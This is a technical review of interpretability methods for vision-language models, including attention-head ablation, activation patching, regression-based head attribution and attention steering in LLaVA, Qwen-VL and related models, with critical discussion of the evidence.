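Researchers can also look for uninformative tokens by decoding them. In *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the image tokens after each layer and recorded the top word. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a patch showing a phone first decoded to meaningless words, then to words such as "phone" after layer 20. Some heavily attended background patches instead decoded to the fragment "kwiet" in layer after layer. The researchers call the tokens for these patches inert tokens.

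They find them in two stages, using descriptions of 500 COCO photographs. The first stage looks for suspicious words. Each image token gets a score that multiplies three quantities:

- the share of layers in which its most frequent word appears
- how often that word is the most frequent one for other image tokens, on a logarithmic scale
- how much attention the token receives during the first ten steps of the reply, also on a logarithmic scale

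A word's score is the average score of all tokens that have it as their most frequent word, and words with unusually high scores become "anchors". The second stage calculates the share of layers in which each token decodes to an anchor. Among the 5% of image tokens that receive the most attention, these shares form two groups, and an automatic threshold between the groups separates the inert tokens from the rest.

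Chen and colleagues argue that this identifies the anomalous tokens more precisely than the sink criterion does. However, the score that defines the anchors includes attention, so inert tokens attract attention partly by construction. A repeated meaningless word also doesn't prove that a token is empty. A few very large coordinates, like those in sinks, could determine the top word while the remaining coordinates still carry information about the image. Attention heads could extract that information because they read the vector through their value matrices, not the unembedding matrix. Measuring the value-output vectors, or blocking access to the tokens, would test this more directly.

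The researchers also compared words for objects in the photographs with words for objects the model had invented. For the 300 heads that attended most to the image, they calculated what share of their attention to the image went to inert tokens. The share tended to be higher for invented objects.

They take this to mean that inert tokens draw attention away from useful evidence and so contribute to hallucination. The causation could also run the other way. If the model is about to write "phone" and the photograph contains no phone, a head that would attend to a phone has no matching patch, so its attention may fall on an inert token by default. Their remedy reduces hallucinations, but it increases the selected heads' attention to all image tokens, including the inert ones, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to block only the inert tokens while the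 model writes and check whether it mentions fewer objects that aren't in the image.

### Attention and correct answers

Even if heads use the regions they attend to, a model may not be more likely to answer correctly when it attends to the right region. Suppose head A uses the dog and adds 1.6 in favour of "brown", but everything else adds 2.0 in favour of "orange". The model then answers "orange". A model might also answer "brown" correctly without any head using this dog, because brown is a common colour for dogs.

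*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the evidence. In the deeper layers of several VLMs, the marked patches received more attention than the unmarked ones, even when the answer was wrong.

The researchers measured how well attention located the evidence using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen other patch, so 50% is chance level. The table gives averages over four datasets, most of them about reading text in documents and photographs.

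| Layers averaged | LLaVA 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 68.2% | 59.4% | 51.3% | 55.4% |
| Second half | 78.0% | 79.5% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| Best layers, with map cleaned | 83.6% | 85.2% | 79.1% | 81.2% |

For the last row, they used annotated examples to choose the best tenth of the layers, and replaced each isolated bright patch with the average of its neighbours. They suspect these patches only share textures or edges with the evidence. Some could instead be attention sinks, which one could check by calculating $\phi(x)$ at those positions.

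These results show that attention often falls on the relevant region, but calling this "seeing" may overstate it. A model could attend to the right line in a photograph of a receipt even if the encoder had not resolved the digits, and a wrong answer would then still be a failure of perception. The attention values are also averages over all heads in a layer, so they don't identify a head that used the evidence.

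Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the question again. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points, with the largest gain in LLaVA-NeXT-7B (from 38.5% to 49.6%). But for LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to decide what to darken, because extracting attention from those models caused memory problems. The gains in those two families therefore don't show that the models had located the evidence themselves. Darkening also changes the input to the vision encoder in all eight models, so part of the improvement may come from better perception rather than better use of what the model had already perceived.

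*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sharply focused attention indicates a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) covers the same models, reports the same main figures and has most of the same authors, so the two papers are best treated as one body of evidence.

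The researchers averaged attention over heads and answer tokens and computed two numbers for each map. The first, spatial entropy, is low when attention is concentrated on a few patches. The second, the region count, is the number of separate bright regions minus one. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the region count (−0.034 to 0.036). Even a correlation of −0.047, the strongest in either interval, would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

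Neither number depends on where the attention falls. A map focused on the pillow can get the same values as one focused on the dog, so the result is about how sharp the attention is, not whether the model attended to the right object. The 3,090 questions also mix yes/no, open-ended, counting and spatial tasks. This could hide a relationship between sharpness and correctness, because correct counting may require attention to several separate regions. But on the yes/no questions alone, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was still only 50.1% to 50.5%.

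Mann and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the heads that had the largest direct logit contributions. The best combination of attention features explained less than 1% of the variation in correctness in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8% in PaliGemma, which corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.28. A classifier trained on attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA predicted correctness with an AUROC of 72.5%. Attention patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, even though it isn't visible in the sharpness of an average map. A classifier trained on the residual stream of a single LLaVA layer reached 95.6%.

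The models still needed the regions that attracted attention. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations. If a model attends to the necessary patches about equally whether it answers correctly or not, masking them will lower accuracy even though attention doesn't predict which answers are right. The main results don't compare this with masking the same number of randomly chosen patches, so part of the drop may come from losing almost a third of the image.

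Some of the other figures conflict. One paper gives an accuracy of 60% for Qwen2-VL with one MLP layer bypassed and the other gives 65%, yet both list a gain of 5 points over a baseline of 55%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the correlations, but the correlations would be more convincing if another group reproduced them.

In one of the group's examples, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar and wrongly answered "No", although its attention was concentrated in a single region. Under the logit lens, the correct answer's logit rose relative to the wrong answer's through the first ten layers, but by layer 14 the wrong answer led by 9.57 logits. Explaining this mistake would require finding which heads and MLP layers reversed the preference between those layers.

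## Removing heads to measure what the answer depends on

When researchers change a head's input or output and rerun the later layers, the change in the logits includes the indirect effects that DLA leaves out. But the result also depends on what replaces the head's original output and on how other heads respond.

### Four ways to change a head

| Intervention | What changes | What a researcher can learn | Main risk |
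|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero | Whether the answer needs anything the head writes | Later layers receive inputs they never met in training |
| Mean ablation | The output becomes its average over many photographs | Whether the answer needs what the head writes about this photograph in particular | The average may already favour the answer |
| Attention knockout on image tokens | The head can't attend to the image | Whether the answer needs what the head reads from the image | The lost attention moves to text tokens |
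| Activation patching | The output becomes the one from a second photograph | Whether the head carries the difference between the photographs | The photographs may differ in unintended ways |

In the example of the brown dog and the orange pillow, head A adds 1.6 to the logit difference between "brown" and "orange". Zero ablation removes all of this. If the head adds 0.5 on average over many photographs, mean ablation removes only 1.1. Knockout stops the head from attending to the image, so all its attention goes to the text tokens, whose average score is 0.25. The head still contributes that 0.25, so knockout removes 1.35. These figures cover only the head's direct contribution and exclude any resulting changes in later components.

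*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) prefers zeroing a head's output to masking its attention, because a masked head can still produce output. Zeroing is the stricter test of the whole head, but masking its attention to image tokens (knockout) better tests whether the answer depends on what the head reads from the image. A head that copies "dog" from the question could prove essential when zeroed even if it reads nothing from the image. Knockout can also damage the model generally. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) checked for this in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* by comparing knockout's effect when the picture showed the right answer with its effect when the picture showed none of the options.

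Replacing a head's output can do damage beyond removing the information it carried. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information the model needed, from "spoofing", in which the new value misleads later layers. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant output that hurts the model's predictions least. In GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation for the median head or MLP layer. All these constants delete the same information, so most of the damage from zero and mean ablation came from spoofing.

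The component rankings from mean ablation nevertheless matched those from patching from a matched sentence much more closely (rank correlation 0.825) than the rankings from zero ablation did (0.590). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because a reduced model had to keep more of its components to perform well. Both results come from text-only models, but the same concern applies to VLMs.

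### The second photograph and the measure

Suppose the second photograph for activation patching shows a black dog. If inserting a head's output from the original run into the black-dog run makes "brown" more likely relative to "black", that output carries usable information about colour. Patching from the black-dog run into the original run tests whether the model's answer depends on getting that information from this head.

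The edit determines what the experiment can trace. Changing the dog's coat from brown to black isolates colour, while painting the dog out of the picture removes all information about it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, saw a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Patching missed most of the three heads that copy the right name when they changed the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence.

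Random noise is a poor substitute for a matched edit. On normal sentences, the three copying heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to a name's embedding, the heads put 26% on the right name and 21% on the other one. The noise disrupted the heads' normal behaviour as well as removing information. Adding noise to a photograph could also disrupt a VLM in this way.

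The choice of measure also affects the result, because a probability can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name had an average probability of only 3% before patching, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. The probability measure missed one of two heads known to work against the right name. With a stronger edit, the starting probability was 0.05% and the probability measure missed both heads, but the logit difference still revealed them. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference.

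### Removing one head at a time

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues, compares removing one head at a time with removing many at once. The researchers asked ten open-weight models "What is the main object in the image?" and requested a single word. The models have 1 to 13 billion parameters and come from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families. The researchers used 200 COCO photographs that each show one main object and for which the model answered correctly. Because the question doesn't mention the object, the model has to get the answer from the picture.

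Blocking a head meant replacing its keys and values at the image tokens with averages over 100 other photographs. The head could still attend to both the image positions and the text, but it received only average content from the image positions. This removes the information the head gets from this particular picture without forcing all its attention onto the text as knockout does.

The measure was the answer's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled so that 0 meant all heads were blocked and 1 meant all were intact. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of this difference.

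Some heads can still matter much more than others. With 1,024 heads, an equal share would be about 0.1%, so a head that contributes 4% would have about forty times that. Self-repair can also make an important head look unimportant when it is the only one removed. Captioning results are consistent with many heads contributing. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a VLM acting as judge rated 83% of captions accurate with no heads removed, 81% with the top 5 vision heads removed, 78% with the top 10 removed, and 66% with the top 20 removed.

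### Head attribution by regression

Kim and colleagues therefore removed random groups of heads and estimated each head's contribution from the results. They adapted the approach from *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), which introduced it for neural networks and other models. Their method, head attribution, works as follows for one photograph.

1. Block a random 75% of the model's heads and record the rescaled logit $\pi$. Repeat this 10,000 times with a different random selection.
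2. Describe each run by a list of numbers $x_h$, with 1 for every intact head and 0 for every blocked head.
3. On 80% of the runs, fit the linear model

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h.$$

4. Use the remaining 20% to check how well the model predicts $\pi$.
5. Rank the heads by their coefficients $\theta_h$.

The fitting method, elastic net, also penalises large coefficients, which makes the linear model less likely to fit noise. On the test runs, the linear model explained an average of 77% to 92% of the variation in the logit, depending on the VLM, and 82% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Adding up the weights of the intact heads therefore predicts the logit fairly well, at least when most heads are blocked.

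A good fit under those conditions doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right for the intact model, so Kim and colleagues ran two more tests. To test faithfulness, they blocked every head and then restored heads in order of their coefficients until the rescaled logit exceeded 0.8. To test completeness, they started with every head intact and blocked heads in the same order until the rescaled logit fell below 0.2. A ranking is better if it needs fewer heads to reach these thresholds.

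In both tests, head attribution needed fewer heads than selecting them at random, by image attention or by single-head removal, and this held for other thresholds. The method also worked better when it blocked more than half of the heads at a time, which makes sense if intact heads otherwise compensate for the blocked ones.

Passing the completeness test took far more heads than passing the faithfulness test, especially in larger models. A small group of heads can produce most of the answer's logit by itself, but when that group is removed, other heads can still supply much of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models use redundant heads for robustness. A short list of sufficient heads may therefore leave out many others that could have produced the answer.

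The important heads were generally in the middle to late layers. Some mattered for nearly all photographs, and others only for certain objects. Similar objects had similar important heads. The coefficients changed little when the question was reworded, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between those for the original wording and those for nine others. The patterns were also consistent across photographs, sketches and clip art.

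### Head importance and image attention

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's coefficient and the attention it gave to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but had little effect on the answer. Selecting heads by their image attention would therefore have been a poor way to find the important ones.

Averaging each head's image attention over all text tokens may have weakened the correlation, because picture information entered the text at only a few of them. A head that attends to the image only at those tokens would get a low average. Attention measured at those tokens might predict a head's importance better.

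To find these tokens, the researchers kept only the heads needed to pass the faithfulness test and stopped individual text tokens from receiving image information. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, only three tokens had a substantial effect: two fragments of the word "Assistant" in the marker that ends the prompt, and the colon after it. When only these three could receive image information, the model kept 97.7% of the logit that the selected heads produced alone. Those heads produced just over 80% of the original effect, so about 78% of it remained. The corresponding figure for the other nine models ranged from 82% to 99%.

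The colon after "Assistant" is the only answer position. When Neo and colleagues blocked only the last token's access to the object, many of LLaVA's answers survived, which may be because information about the object still reached the colon through the fragments of "Assistant".

Kim and colleagues found that hardly any image information entered at the words of the question, whereas Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found an important route through them. The different questions used may again explain part of this disagreement. The interventions also differ. Kim and colleagues replaced the image content with an average, which keeps any information common to most photographs.

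Kim and colleagues then applied the regression to image tokens in the LLaVA models, blocking a random 75% of the tokens at a time rather than heads. Most of the important tokens were on the main object, but only a few of the object's tokens mattered. Some important tokens were in the background, and they suggest that the vision encoder may store information about the whole picture there.

For image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, importance and attention had a correlation of 0.70, so attention accounted for about half of the variation in importance. This correlation is much stronger than the one for heads, but it used a different measure of attention. For each image token, the researchers weighted attention by the importance of the head and of the text token that received the information. Once the experiments had identified the important heads, the attention of those heads was a useful but imperfect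 guide to the important patches. Many heavily attended tokens had little effect, and some of them may have been attention sinks.

### Regression compared with DLA

DLA divides up the logit from one normal run. Head attribution estimates how much the logit changes, on average, when a head regains access to the picture while most other heads are blocked. An invented three-head circuit shows how far these measures can differ. A "finder" head locates the dog, and a "copier" head uses that location to copy "dog" to the answer position. A "backup" head also needs the finder, but copies only if the copier fails. The model names the dog if the finder and at least one of the other two heads work.

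| Head | Share of the logit under DLA | Loss when removed alone | Gain when patched in alone | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Copier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

DLA identifies only the copier, because the copier writes the answer. Removing one head at a time identifies only the finder, because the backup takes over when the copier is removed. For the patching column, each head's output from the original photograph is inserted into a run on a copy without the dog. The copier's output restores the answer because it already contains "dog". The finder's output gives the dog's location, which doesn't help because the copy has no dog there.

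The regression gives all three heads some credit. If each head is intact in a quarter of the runs, independently of the others, then restoring the finder helps whenever the copier or the backup is intact, which happens with probability $1 - 0.75^2 = 0.44$. Restoring the copier helps only when the finder is intact and the backup is blocked, which happens with probability $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.19$. The coefficients would change if a different share of heads were blocked, and they can't show that the backup normally does nothing.

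A linear model explains only about half of the variation in this circuit because the heads depend so strongly on each other. Kim and colleagues obtained 77% to 92%, which suggests that such dependence has less influence on object naming, though some remains.

In a real VLM, the measures should also disagree when information reaches the answer through another text token. If one head copies "dog" from the image to a fragment of "Assistant" and another copies it from there to the colon, head attribution credits the first head and DLA credits the second. A head that reads only text can have a large DLA score but a head-attribution coefficient of zero, because blocking its access to the image changes nothing. Erasure can also make the measures disagree.

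The measures should agree best on late heads that copy information directly from the image to the answer position, provided that no other head can replace them. Both measures must also be applied to the same logit quantity. Head attribution as Kim and colleagues used it subtracts the vocabulary average, so it isn't directly comparable with DLA for "brown" against "orange", which uses the difference between those two logits. Kim and colleagues did not include DLA in their comparison of methods, so their results don't show how often the two rankings differ.

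DLA needs far less computation than head attribution because it takes one run instead of 10,000. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, head attribution took about 0.81 hours per photograph on one graphics processor, or roughly 160 hours for 200 photographs. Spending 50 minutes on a single puzzling answer may be acceptable, but for a large dataset it would make sense to use DLA first and apply the regression to a sample.

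### Heads that help and heads that hurt

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) searched for heads that support correct answers and heads that cause mistakes. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B using 12,647 questions about attributes, objects and relations, such as whether an object is red. Most questions had only two possible answers.

The researchers first located the important layers by activation patching with edited pictures. They used GPT-4o to generate a change to each question, such as "red" to "green", and image-editing software to make the matching change to only the relevant region of the picture. They discarded about 10% of the edits after inspection, and kept examples where the model answered correctly for the original picture and incorrectly for the edited one. At the last token, the most influential attention layer came before the most influential MLP layer in both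 models (layers 16 and 18 in LLaVA, 13 and 23 in InstructBLIP). They conclude that attention retrieves the relevant information and MLP layers have more influence on the final decision.

Wang and colleagues tested individual heads by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, a method they used again in HONES. "Positive" heads are those whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly. "Negative" heads are those whose replacement most increased that probability on questions the model had got wrong. The table shows average accuracy after changes to the top ten heads of each kind.

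| Change | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Remove ten positive heads | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Remove ten negative heads | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Strengthen positive and weaken negative heads | 89.5% | 91.7% |

The positive heads clearly mattered more than random ones, but LLaVA lost only 2.4 percentage points without them. This fits the evidence that other heads can supply much of the same information.

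The gains from removing negative heads are harder to interpret because the researchers chose heads whose removal helped with questions the model had got wrong, then measured accuracy on the same dataset. When they chose heads using a random 10% of the questions, strengthening and weakening them raised LLaVA's accuracy by 2.7 points, about half the gain from using all the questions.

On POPE, a different dataset, the same changes to LLaVA raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The share of present objects that the model correctly confirmed rose more, from 76.7% to about 80%, so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to answer "yes". Three of LLaVA's negative heads, all in its last three layers, were the same for attributes, objects and relations. These heads could cause a general bias toward one of the two answers. A test with balanced "yes" and "no" questions could check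 this.

### Heads for naming and heads for locating

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) investigated whether LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter InternVL-3.5 use the same heads to recognise an object and to say where it is. For each COCO photograph, they used software to make a copy with one object removed and the background filled in. They kept only pairs in which all the models recognised the object in the original but did not report it in the copy, leaving 2,248 objects.

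Drawing a box around an object and naming it both depended heavily on the object's own image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing these tokens with an average token reduced accuracy from 35.3% to 5.9% at drawing the box and from 58.1% to 19.4% at naming the object. Replacing the same number of random tokens reduced accuracy by only 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively.

To find the heads, Schaumlöffel and colleagues used 50 of the photographs. They recorded one head's output at the prompt tokens on the original photograph and inserted it into a run on the copy without the object. They then computed the "mediation fraction",

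$$\mathrm{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{copy}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{copy}} - P_{\text{original}}},$$

where $P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is higher when the model finds the answer less likely. A value of 1 means that the head's output restores the answer completely, and a negative value means that it makes the answer less likely.

This measure gives extra weight to improvements made while perplexity is high. If the perplexity is 8 for the copy and 2 for the original, a head that lowers it from 8 to 4 gets a score of 0.67, although it accounts for only half of the increase in log probability. Using perplexity instead of log probability doesn't change the order of heads on a single photograph, but it can change their order when scores are averaged across photographs.

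Most heads with substantial scores were in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and layers 16 to 22 in InternVL. In LLaVA, only two of the top ten heads for naming were also in the top ten for locating, and in InternVL only one was. Among the top 50, the overlap was 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version and 18 in InternVL. The researchers describe the main heads for the two tasks as largely distinct, but the overlap of 20 in LLaVA-1.5-7B also indicates considerable common processing, since two random sets of 50 heads in that model would share about 2.4 on average.

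Schaumlöffel and colleagues then set heads to zero in order of their scores. Removing the top heads for locating objects reduced accuracy at drawing boxes much more than removing heads with scores near zero did. Removing the top heads for naming objects also caused a large drop in this accuracy. They infer that the model identifies an object before locating it. The order of these two steps is less certain than the models' dependence on these heads, because zeroing many heads can cause general damage and the low-scoring control heads probably came more often from other layers.

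The study concludes that a handful of heads carry nearly the entire effect, whereas Kim and colleagues measured many small effects. The results may differ because the experiments worked in opposite directions. Schaumlöffel and colleagues added one head's output to a run without the object, while Kim and colleagues' single-head test removed one head from an otherwise intact run. A head can restore much of an answer by itself and still be replaceable, like the copier in the three-head circuit. The many negative scores, especially in InternVL, may also arise because the inserted output conflicts with the rest of the run, which used a different picture.

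### Heads linked to invented objects

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) removed heads to choose which ones to retrain. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 200 COCO photographs and ranked its heads by how much less they attended to the image around mentions of invented objects than around mentions of real ones. They then removed heads one at a time, including some the ranking had not selected, and measured the change in the log probability of the invented words. They chose the 32 heads with the largest effects, which were spread over 19 layers.

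The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to make these heads favour COCO's reference captions over LLaVA's own captions with invented objects. During generation, they also lowered the logits of object words whenever the heads gave less than 8% of their attention to the image. This penalty was mild, subtracting only 0.8 from a word's logit even when the heads gave no attention to the image.

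With both the adapter and the penalty, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37.0% to 23.0% on 400 new photographs, and the share of object mentions that were invented fell from 15.6% to 9.6%. The adapter alone reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 26.5%, and the penalty alone reduced it to 31.0%. But with both changes, caption length also fell from 61.1 words to 29.6, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%.

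Sandhu and colleagues tested the choice of heads by training the same kind of adapter on random heads from the same layers. On a separate set of 200 photographs, 40.0% of captions contained an invented object with the random-head adapter, about the same as without an adapter, compared with 10.0% with the selected-head adapter. This is good evidence that changing the selected heads is more effective. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the selected-head adapter left invented objects in 26.5% of captions on the main set of 400 photographs.

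The shorter captions account for at least part of the improvement. When the researchers limited all captions to 64 tokens, the unchanged model averaged 49.5 words, and 10.7% of its object mentions were invented. The changed model averaged 27.9 words, with 9.1% invented. At a limit of 128 tokens, the share was 17.9% for the unchanged model and 9.2% for the changed one. LLaVA therefore seems to invent more objects as its descriptions get longer, and much of the benefit comes from avoiding that increase. Sandhu and colleagues call for a comparison at equal caption length, which would show how much of the remaining difference comes from better use of the image.

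## Testing heads that were selected by where they look

Kim et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. ranked heads by the effects of intervening on them, which takes far more runs of the model than recording attention does. Many researchers therefore pick heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image, then test whether the model uses them. The evidence of use has to come from that test, and its result depends on how the researchers picked the heads, what they did to them and which other heads they used for comparison.

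### Scoring heads by attention

Kadir and Sonntag write the usual score in a general form. For head $h$, it is

$$M_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{examples}}\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\,\sum_{p \in R} \alpha^{h}_{i,p},$$

where $R$ is the set of image tokens on the target region, $Q$ is the set of text positions whose attention goes into the score, and $\alpha^{h}_{i,p}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to image token $p$. The researcher has to choose the images, the question and the positions in $Q$.

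The choice of query positions $Q$ can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose that in the example of the brown dog and the orange pillow, head A gives the dog patches 0.30 of its attention at the last prompt token, and head G gives them 0.60 at the word "dog" and 0.02 everywhere else. Head A ranks higher if $Q$ contains only the last token, and head G ranks higher if $Q$ contains only the word "dog". Averaging over the six tokens of "What colour is the dog?" lowers head G's score to 0.12, because it attends strongly to the dog patches at only one of them.

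### Gaze heads

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads that attend to whichever part of an image the model is describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. They scored each head by its attention from the last prompt token to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips. They called the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads (8.7%) gaze heads.

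They then tested whether these heads could steer the answer. They asked a general question about a strip and forced the gaze heads to attend to one panel by adding 10,000 to the heads' attention scores for that panel's tokens before the softmax and subtracting 10,000 from those for the other panels' tokens. Another language model judged which panel the answer described. The table shows how often that was the panel the heads were forced to attend to, over 3,000 combinations of strip and panel.

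| Heads redirected | 10 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze heads | 45.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads with unusually high image attention | 10.0% | 69.0% |
| Heads with spatially concentrated image attention | 24.3% | 60.2% |
| Random heads | 9.8% | 14.6% |

Redirecting all 1,152 heads produced mostly meaningless text and a score of 0.9%. On COCO photographs, steering the gaze heads to an object made the model name that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when random heads were steered.

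The results were much weaker for the LLaVA models. With the best number of heads for each model, steering reached 39.0% in LLaVA-1.5-13B, compared with 13.8% for random heads, and 35.3% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, compared with 26.7%. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that gaze heads may develop only when training also changes the vision encoder.

The 83.1% figure came from the wording of the question that gave the highest result. Four other wordings gave lower results, down to 64.7%, although random heads never exceeded about 16% with any wording. The random result also depends on which heads the researchers draw from. Random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, but random heads with below-median gaze scores gave 38.6%. The comparison is also harder to interpret because an answer almost identical to the unsteered one counted as a miss. A set of heads with no influence would therefore score close to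 zero, not the 16.7% expected from guessing.

Steering shows that these heads can determine what the model describes when a researcher controls their attention, but not that the model depends on them when no one changes their attention.

### Visual retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) masked attention heads to test whether models depend on them. The models had to draw a box around an object described in words. The researchers scored each head by how much attention the output tokens that spelled out the box gave to the image tokens inside the correct box. They called the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads and masked 20 at a time, about 1.7% to 2.6% of a model's heads.

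In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered accuracy on RefCOCO, a standard set of such descriptions, to about 7%, compared with 86% when they masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote valid boxes but put them in the wrong places, so the masking had not simply destroyed its ability to respond. Park and colleagues found large drops in all eleven VLMs they tested. The same heads also mattered for other tasks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them lowered accuracy on a spatial reasoning benchmark from 78.2% to 36.9%, while masking random heads lowered it to 76.4%.

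Some of these heads seem to come from the underlying language model. Magma-8B and a version of LLaVA-NeXT share a Llama 3 backbone but have different vision encoders and training. Masking the heads found in LLaVA-NeXT reduced Magma's accuracy from 68.8% to 0.0%, and masking the heads found in Magma reduced LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. This agrees with Yu and Ananiadou's view that visual training builds on heads the language model already had.

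Park and colleagues also compared several versions of the score. Masking the heads found by reading attention from the output tokens did more damage than masking those found by reading it from the prompt. According to Kadir and Sonntag, the random comparison was a single set of 20 heads. A drop after masking also can't by itself show whether the heads carry evidence about the object or matter for almost any task.

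### Twelve ways to select heads in one model

Gandikota and Bau's steering results and Park and colleagues' masking results are hard to compare, because the tasks, tests and controls all differ. Kadir and Sonntag therefore applied both tests to the same sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They built the sets by combining three choices:

- the question, which either gave a panel's number or named an object ("Find the truck.")
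- the positions in $Q$, which were the last prompt token, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the model's reply
- the images, which were strips of comic panels or strips of COCO photographs

This gave 12 sets of 100 heads, including sets chosen by versions of both published methods. The table shows how many heads two sets shared when only one choice in the selection method differed. Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine.

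| What differed | Heads in common (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, except which half of the data they used | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 |
| Question | 55 |
| Positions | 49 |

More data would therefore hardly change which heads the score selects. But computing it at different positions or on different questions selects quite different heads, so a claim to have found "the visual heads" of this model needs to include the positions and questions used.

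For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a grid and asked a question whose four lettered options each matched one photograph. Using the same bias of 10,000 as Gandikota and Bau, they steered the selected heads towards the photograph for the correct option, then towards another photograph. The steering score is the probability of the correct letter in the first case minus its probability in the second, so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35 would give a score of 0.25. The subtraction cancels out any general preference for the letter.

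In the masking test, the model was shown one photograph and asked which of four options the photograph contained, while the selected heads were prevented from attending to any image token. The masking score is the resulting drop in the probability of the correct letter, minus the drop when the photograph showed none of the options.

They compared each selected set with 20 random sets that had as many heads from each layer as it did. The table shows seven of the 12 selected sets.

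| Question and positions | Images | Steering, selected | Steering, random mean | Masking, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel number, last token | Comics | −0.003 | −0.039 | −0.009 |
| Panel number, last token | COCO | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |
| Named object, last token | Comics | −0.303 | 0.303 | 0.002 |
| Named object, question tokens | Comics | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.116 |
| Named object, question tokens | COCO | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |
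| Named object, reply tokens | Comics | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.030 |
| Named object, reply tokens | COCO | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.010 |

### Random heads can steer too

None of the 12 selected sets steered better than all of its random sets. The set that did best relative to its controls was chosen from comics with named objects and question tokens, and two of its 20 random sets scored at least as high. Scores for the random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one could have made almost any selection look good or bad.

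Random heads can steer the answer partly because a head that has to attend to one photograph can copy only from that photograph's tokens. If it copies any useful information about objects, it will push the answer towards that photograph, even if it would normally attend elsewhere. When 100 heads all copy from the same photograph, their combined effect can be large.

A bias of 10,000 also removes the heads' attention to text. Suppose a head normally gives 0.05 of its attention to the chosen photograph, 0.15 to the rest of the image and 0.80 to text. A bias of 10,000 moves practically all of its attention to the photograph, while a bias of 3 gives the photograph about 0.55 and leaves 0.44 for text. Strong steering may therefore stop heads from performing other functions that the answer requires, with unpredictable effects on the result.

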